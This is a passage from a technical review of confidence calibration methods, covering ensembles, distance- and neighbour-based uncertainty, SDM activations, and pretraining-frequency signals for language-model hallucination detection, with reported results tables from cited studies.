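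Wu and Gales found smaller differences. They compared using one temperature per member before averaging with using a single temperature afterwards. For the small LeNet, the ECE was 0.032 with separate temperatures and 0.022 with the single one. For three stronger networks, the two ECEs differed by at most 0.003. Wu and Gales probably chose the members' temperatures to suit the average, since their other results show that calibrating each member separately leaves the ensemble underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery likewise found that a shared temperature fitted to the ensemble's final probabilities works about equally well before or after averaging.

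A single temperature still adjusts only the averaged probabilities, so it treats two members that predict 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9 the same as two that both predict 0.5/0.5. Wu and Gales fitted six temperatures for different ranges of confidence, which reduced the ECE of a Wide ResNet ensemble from 0.018 to 0.012, but the choice of temperature still depends only on the average. Heiss and colleagues instead calibrate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty jointly, which requires the members' separate predictions.

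### Disagreement compared with distance

An ensemble needs no stored training examples after training. This helps when the data are private, such as patients' scans, and can save memory. Five ResNet-50 networks take up about 0.5 gigabytes, compared with 10.5 gigabytes for the representations of every ImageNet training image. But an ensemble requires more computation. Five networks take five times as long to train and, if they run one after another, five times as long to classify an image. In the test by Sun and colleagues, an exact neighbour search increased the time of one network by less than half. SNGP also runs only one network, yet Liu and colleagues found it about as well calibrated as an ensemble of ten.

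Disagreement among ensemble members doesn't necessarily keep growing as an input moves away from the training data, although the distance to its nearest neighbours can. Hein and colleagues proved that a typical ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 far from the data. The confidence of an ensemble of such networks therefore approaches the share of members that vote for the winning class. If four of five members classify an input as the digit "1", the ensemble's confidence approaches 0.8. If all five do, it approaches 1 and the mutual information, which measures their disagreement, approaches 0, even if the input looks nothing like a digit.

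Members with the same design and training data can easily share such mistakes. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then mixed in sequences from 60 unknown classes. The ensemble did better than every alternative they tried, but fewer than 65% of its predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

Rahaman and Thiery trained ensembles on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and sorted the test images by distance to the nearest training image, measured in the representation of a separate network trained without labels. The entropy of the ensembles' predictions rose with distance, but accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the ensembles became more overconfident, or less underconfident. Disagreement among the models increased too little with distance. A single temperature could not correct this because the calibration error also changed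 with distance.

### Cheaper ensembles and combinations

Several methods approximate an ensemble with fewer computing resources by sharing weights among the members. BatchEnsemble keeps one set of weights and gives each member two short lists of numbers that rescale the rows and columns of each layer. In a layer with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, each member adds only 2,000 numbers to the million shared weights. Masked ensembles switch off a different fixed set of units for each member, and packed ensembles run several small networks side by side within one. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes all three as attempts to match the uncertainty estimates of a full ensemble with far fewer resources.

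These methods share the problems of full ensembles. Abe and colleagues tested BatchEnsemble, dropout and MIMO, in which one network learns to make several predictions at once. None was more robust under shift than a single network that did equally well on familiar data. Averaging also makes dropout underconfident. On CIFAR-100 with mixup, Rahaman and Thiery found an ECE of 0.049 for individual models and 0.091 for their average.

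Members that share weights or training history also have less opportunity to differ. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues copied a language model partway through training, then trained the copies separately. The later the copies branched off, the less they disagreed, and the decline followed a regular curve. Shared training may also limit disagreement in LoRA ensembles, which save computation by adding small sets of trainable weights to one pretrained model. Their members inherit everything that the shared model learned, including its mistakes.

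A credal method reports a range of probabilities instead of one average, so members that predict 0.9 and 0.1 would give a range from 0.1 to 0.9. *Learning Credal Ensembles* argues that when the members come from an ordinary ensemble, this range reflects only their random starting weights. It therefore trains the members by distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares a model for unfavourable changes in the data. Their disagreement can then also reflect how future data might differ from the training data.

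To combine distance with disagreement, a developer could average the members' probabilities and then divide the logarithms of the averages by a temperature that rises with neighbour distance, as density-aware calibration does for one network. Distance would lower confidence on an unfamiliar input even if all members agreed, and disagreement would lower it on an input that looks familiar but that the members classify differently. The growing overconfidence that Rahaman and Thiery measured suggests that there is overconfidence for this method to reduce. The method would fail where the representation does not capture the change, as with the cloudy satellite images, unless the members disagreed about them. Like density-aware calibration, it might also not carry over to inputs much farther away than the calibration data.

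## Neighbourhood-based confidence in language models

Most of the methods above need stored training examples and a fixed list of classes. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually comes with neither, so researchers who adapt these methods have to choose other reference data and other ways to judge an answer.

### Choosing the reference data

Language models learn mainly through pretraining, in which they predict the next token in text. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) give two reasons not to measure an answer's distance from that text. The text is extremely large and seldom public, and a model may do badly on parts of it, so an answer that resembles it may still be wrong. They instead give the model questions with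 known answers and use only the answers it got right as reference data.

Other methods also use labelled examples from a single task, so they measure distance from those examples rather than from the model's training data. If the reference set contains only medical questions, a question about the capital of France lies far from all of them, although the answer probably appears thousands of times in the training data. A distance-based method would lower the confidence assigned to an answer that is almost certainly right.

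The model may also have seen the labelled examples during pretraining. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) notes that the size and secrecy of pretraining data make it hard to guarantee that a calibration set is held out. If the model has already read the calibration questions with their answers, a correction fitted to them will probably leave it overconfident on new questions, as a correction fitted to the training set would.

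Free text also makes it harder to define a correct prediction. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are both right, but the model divides its probability among these and many other wordings, so a low probability for one of them need not indicate doubt. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, replace exact matches with a score for how similar two answers are. The expected score is the chosen answer's average similarity to other answers sampled from the model, and the actual score is its similarity to a correct answer. Their version of ECE is the average gap between the two, so a group of answers with an expected score of 0.8 and an actual score of 0.6 contributes a gap of 0.2. They measure epistemic uncertainty as how much the model predicts its expected score would improve with more worked examples in the prompt.

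### The SDM activation

*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2025) avoids the problem of free text by asking the model yes-or-no questions, which leaves two classes. A small additional network, trained on labelled examples of the task, converts the language model's representation into 1,000 numbers and computes new logits from them. The language model does not change. The similarity-distance-magnitude (SDM) activation, which uses three quantities, then replaces the softmax.

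The similarity q is the number of consecutive training examples, starting with the nearest, that the classifier labelled correctly and with the same label it now predicts. If the eight nearest examples qualify and the ninth does not, q is 8, even if later ones qualify.

To calculate the percentile-based distance d, the method first measures how far the input is from its nearest training example. For each class, it then finds the share of held-out examples that were closer to their own nearest training example. The distance d is 1 minus the largest share. If 90% of the held-out positive examples and 70% of the negative ones were closer, d is 0.1. Despite its name, d is high for inputs near the training data, and it is 0 for an input farther away than all the held-out examples of some class.

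The magnitude is the logit zₖ. The three combine as

probability of class k = (2 + q)^(d × zₖ) / Σⱼ (2 + q)^(d × zⱼ)

The table shows the confidence for logits of 1 and 0.

| Method | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.73 |
| SDM, q = 8 and d = 0.5 | 0.76 |
| SDM, q = 0 and d = 0.5 | 0.59 |
| SDM, any q and d = 0 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the base is 10 and the exponents are 0.5 and 0, so the confidence is 3.16 / (3.16 + 1) = 0.76. The formula is equivalent to giving each input its own temperature, 1 / (d × ln(2 + q)), which is 0.87 in the second row and 2.89 in the third. kNN-UE similarly sets a temperature from the distances and labels of neighbours. Far from the data, d reaches exactly 0, so confidence does not approach 1 as it can with a ReLU network and an ordinary softmax.

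The similarity q is sensitive to individual examples. If an annotator mislabelled the single nearest one, q is 0, however many good matches come after it. It also depends on the size of the reference set, because ten times as many examples of the same kind would make the runs of matches roughly ten times as long. The logarithm reduces this effect. Raising q from 8 to 98 only doubles ln(2 + q), which increases the confidence in the second row from 0.76 to 0.91.

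Similarity restores much of the confidence that distance alone would remove. Schmaltz tested this on the calibration set of film reviews, accepting only predictions with a probability of at least 0.95. With a softmax whose logits were multiplied by d, 55% of predictions met this threshold, compared with 81% with the full SDM activation. The accepted predictions were 99% accurate in both cases.

### Searching for a high-reliability region

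An SDM probability of 0.95 does not guarantee 95% accuracy, so Schmaltz adds a search for a region where the classifier meets a chosen target. The search first reduces q when the probability p of the predicted class is low:

q′ = the smaller of q and (2 + q)^p

With q = 98 and p = 0.9, q′ is 100^0.9 = 63. With p = 0.5, it is only 10.

For a target of 0.95, the search starts with all calibration examples that have a q′ above 0. It checks whether at least 95% of the examples in each class receive a probability of 0.95 or more for that class. If not, it discards the examples with the lowest q′ and checks again. The first value of q′ that passes becomes the minimum for new inputs. The method accepts a new prediction only if its q′ reaches this minimum and its probability exceeds the threshold for the predicted class. If no value passes, the method rejects every prediction.

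Schmaltz tested this on Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Mixtral 8x7B (47 billion). The first task used 18,000 film reviews for training and calibration, then other reviews and 4,750 short social media posts for testing. The second used 6,000 labelled true or false statements built from templates, then 245 statements written by a language model for testing. The table compares the SDM method with temperature scaling of the original model and with a newly trained Bayesian last layer, all with a target of 0.95. Each cell gives the approximate share of predictions accepted, followed by the accuracy of those predictions.

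| Test | Temperature scaling | Bayesian last layer | SDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Phi-3.5 | 90%, 95% | 82%, 99% | 68%, 99% |
| Film reviews, Mixtral | 98%, 94% | 87%, 99% | 74%, 99% |
| Social media posts, Phi-3.5 | 79%, 84% | 7%, 94% | under 2%, 100% |
| Social media posts, Mixtral | 90%, 71% | 12%, 96% | 2%, 95% |
| Fact-checking, Phi-3.5 | 75%, 88% | 38%, 88% | 12%, 100% |
| Fact-checking, Mixtral | 93%, 75% | 35%, 94% | none |

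### Reliability bought with refusal

The SDM method kept its accepted predictions accurate under shift mainly by accepting very few. Suppose a company uses Phi-3.5 to sort 1,000 social media posts. With temperature scaling, it would accept about 790 answers, 664 right and 126 wrong. With SDM, it would accept fewer than 20, probably all of them right. If rejected posts are left unsorted, SDM is the better choice only if one wrong answer does more harm than about five right answers do good.

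Some of the advantage over temperature scaling comes from the extra trained network. When Schmaltz applied temperature scaling to a similar network on top of Phi-3.5, the scaled network accepted only about 7% of the posts, with 87% accuracy. The comparison also fixes the target instead of the share of posts accepted. A stricter threshold would make the other methods more selective too, so the table does not show which method ranks predictions best.

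On Mixtral's posts, the Bayesian last layer accepted about six times as many predictions as SDM, with slightly higher accuracy. But only 79% of its accepted "negative" predictions were right, compared with 95% for SDM. Schmaltz designed the search to reach the target for each class separately, which matters when one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other.

The method can switch abruptly between accepting and refusing. For Mixtral on fact-checking, no region of the calibration data met the target of 0.95, so the method refused every test statement. With a target of 0.94, it accepted 19% of them with 96% accuracy, although only 80% of the roughly ten statements it called false were actually false. Developers can at least take a complete refusal as a sign that the classifier or its data are too weak for the target.

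The small number of accepted predictions also limits what these tests can establish. For Phi-3.5, the 12% of statements accepted in fact-checking amount to about 29, all true statements that the model called true. A classifier that is right 90% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting 29 in a row right.

Both tasks have only two classes, and the reports describing the two models date from 2024. Schmaltz works for Reexpress AI, the company that publishes the method's software, so independent tests would be valuable. The method needs the language model's internal representations, which commercial services often withhold. In *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*, Schmaltz (2025) suggests building a substitute from whatever output the service provides, and also proposes a language model with SDM verification built in.

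### Distances for generated summaries and translations

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) applied the Mahalanobis distance to summarization and translation models in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They average the token representations of the input and the output separately. Because these tasks have no classes, they fit a single Gaussian to the training inputs and another to the reference outputs.

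Long or unusual texts can be far from any Gaussian, so the researchers also fit one to general web text and subtract the distance to it:

relative distance = distance to the training data − distance to general text

A document with squared distances of 900 from the training data and 1,000 from general text scores −100, which marks it as familiar. If the second distance were 850, the score would be +50, a sign that the document resembles ordinary web text more than it resembles the training data.

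They trained a model to summarise BBC news articles and tested how well each score distinguished these articles from other texts. The usual score for generated text is perplexity, which is low when the model gives its own output a high probability. The table shows the AUROCs for scores computed from the output.

| Test documents | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
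| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | 0.665 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Chat conversations (SAMSum) | 0.851 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

Perplexity did worse than chance on the CNN and Daily Mail articles because the model was more confident on them than on BBC articles. A common failure on the CNN and Daily Mail articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted", a stock phrase that a model can write with high confidence whatever the article is about.

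Distance was less reliable for translation. On legal texts, the relative distance of the output had an AUROC of only 0.355, so the method scored these texts as more familiar than the ordinary test sentences. The legal texts shared more single words with the training data than any other test set did. Their translations were also among the best, so failing to flag them may have done little harm.

In Ren and colleagues' experiments, distance indicated which source a document resembled but was a poor predictor of summary quality on familiar articles. They had people rate summaries from 1 to 5 and used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well each score ranked the summaries. On BBC articles, the familiar source, τ was 0.256 for perplexity and only 0.053 for the relative distance of the output. When they included documents from three other sources,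 τ was 0.300 for perplexity and 0.385 for distance. Adding the percentile ranks of the two scores raised τ to 0.415.

### Distances for every token

The same approach fails when a general-purpose model answers questions. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that distances based on an answer's average representation mostly ranked answers about as well as chance. They therefore measure the distance of every token at every layer, then average these distances over the tokens to get one number per layer. A linear regression combines these numbers with the probability of the whole answer to predict the answer's quality.

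Fitting the Gaussians only to tokens from good answers, instead of from all answers, raised the prediction rejection ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on two of the eleven data sets. This ratio, also used in the next table, is 0 when withholding the most uncertain answers helps no more than withholding random ones, and 1 when the uncertainty scores rank the answers perfectly.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. Semantic entropy samples several answers (five here), groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. For the last column, the researchers trained the regression on the other data sets only.

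| Questions | Answer probability | Semantic entropy | Distance regression, same data | Distance regression, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 0.405 | 0.220 | 0.816 | 0.681 |
| Science (SciQ) | 0.582 | 0.466 | 0.542 | 0.598 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.277 | 0.171 | 0.353 | 0.122 |
| Medicine (MedQUAD) | 0.356 | 0.007 | 0.575 | 0.304 |

When the training questions were similar to the test questions, the regression beat semantic entropy in all four rows. It added 5% to 8% to the running time, compared with 315% to 700% for the sampling methods. But the regression was trained on labelled answers, which semantic entropy does not need. On short trivia questions, the best sampling method scored slightly higher than the regression (0.714 compared with 0.702).

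On unfamiliar kinds of question, the regression scored lower than answer probability alone for TruthfulQA and MedQUAD. A different way of combining distance with answer probability was more stable. It scored 0.283 and 0.355 on these datasets, almost the same as answer probability alone, so distance no longer helped but did no harm. The models had at most nine billion parameters. The scale measures only ranking, so a developer would still have to calibrate the scores.

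### The record on similar questions

Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, produce a probability without access to the model's internals. They point out that the best current models are available only as black boxes. Their method reuses results from the tests on labelled questions that developers nearly always run before using a model.

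A separate model turns each question into a vector. For a new question, the method finds the k most similar labelled questions and records how similar each one is and whether the language model answered it correctly. It also computes the mean and standard deviation of both. With k = 10, this gives 24 numbers, to which the method adds any existing scores, such as semantic entropy or the language model's stated confidence. A simple classifier, trained on a separate part of the labelled data, uses all of these to estimate the probability that the answer is correct.

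Suppose the model states a confidence of 0.95 but answered only four of the ten most similar questions correctly. The classifier can learn how much weight to give the stated confidence and the accuracy on similar questions, whereas a rescaling method would use only the 0.95. Mbacke and colleagues report that such classifiers consistently outperformed the original scores across several data sets and models and produced well-calibrated probabilities. No single type of classifier was best for every task. Adding the full question vector as an input did not consistently help, probably because learning from so many numbers requires more data.

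The neighbours depend only on the question. If the model answers the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, its record on similar questions is the same in both cases, so only the other scores can distinguish the two answers.

### How often a fact appears in pretraining

For the few models with public pretraining data, researchers can measure familiarity directly, usually by counting how often a phrase occurs in that data. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that models answer fewer questions correctly when the relevant people and things are rare in the data. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that confidence doesn't fall to match this drop in accuracy, so researchers could in principle use the counts to correct it.

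In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested whether phrase counts in the training data can help detect wrong answers. They used RedPajama-INCITE, a model family whose 1.3 trillion tokens of training text are public, and counted how often sequences of one to five tokens from each question, and shorter sequences from each answer, appeared in that text. For questions that the model had to answer from memory, the counts for the question's phrases separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.6. The average probability of the answer's tokens consistently separated them better. Very common answers were often wrong, possibly because the model falls back on stock phrases.

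They then trained classifiers on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On TriviaQA, adding counts raised the accuracy of a small decision tree from 77.3% to 78.1%. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, it rose from 58.8% to 72.7%, but a single threshold on the answer's probability reached 64.2%, and results varied widely between runs. The larger set of inputs also included the question's probability, so the counts may not account for the whole gain.

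Exact counts are a crude measure of exposure. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) notes that a sentence reprinted with different punctuation does not count as a copy, so the count is only a lower limit. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) searched for thousands of scientific papers and found that average counts dropped dramatically when it changed how it wrote the title and author. It concludes that such counts do not reliably measure how common a fact is. Some developers still use them to decide when a model needs help. *QuCo-RAG* (2025), for example, uses corpus statistics to trigger a search for outside documents.

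### Popular but wrong answers

A frequent phrase can also make a wrong answer look familiar. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. The researchers could not see the pretraining data, so they estimated popularity from Wikipedia. Depending on the data set, about 40% to 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the right one. A model that has not learned who directed a film may name a more famous director instead.

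For films and songs, models tended to be more confident in a wrong answer when it appeared with the question's subject in more Wikipedia articles. For GPT-3.5 on songs, the rank correlation was 0.66 after controlling for other measures of popularity. The link nearly vanished for basketball players, probably because players and cities rarely appear together. These correlations do not prove that popularity causes the overconfidence.

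Right answers still tended to appear with the subject more often than wrong ones did, so counting how often the two appear together can improve confidence estimates. Ni and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict correctness from the answer's probability, with and without this count. The table gives averages over the models and data sets. The last column shows how often a yes-or-no decision based on the score correctly identified whether the answer was right.

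| Method | ECE | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.356 | 77.1% |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.150 | 76.7% |
| Stated confidence | 0.371 | 62.9% |
| Isotonic regression on answer probability | 0.038 | 77.1% |
| Neural network, answer probability only | 0.052 | 77.1% |
| Neural network, with the count | 0.050 | 82.6% |

Nearly all of the improvement in ECE came from ordinary recalibration, which needs no information about popularity. The count instead improved the ranking, raising AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877. When the researchers kept the natural proportions of right and wrong answers, the count raised ECE slightly, from 0.031 to 0.041, but lowered the Brier score from 0.103 to 0.081.

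The comparison with sampling is not quite fair, because the researchers did not recalibrate the agreement score. Stated confidence did worst on both measures. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also found stated confidence unreliable, and found it worse calibrated in models trained to follow instructions than in their base models.

The count's benefit to ranking partly carried over to new kinds of question, but the calibration did not. When Ni and colleagues fitted the network on one data set and tested it on another, adding the count raised the AUROC from 0.828 to 0.845. The ECE was 0.137 without the count and 0.147 with it, both several times higher than on familiar questions.
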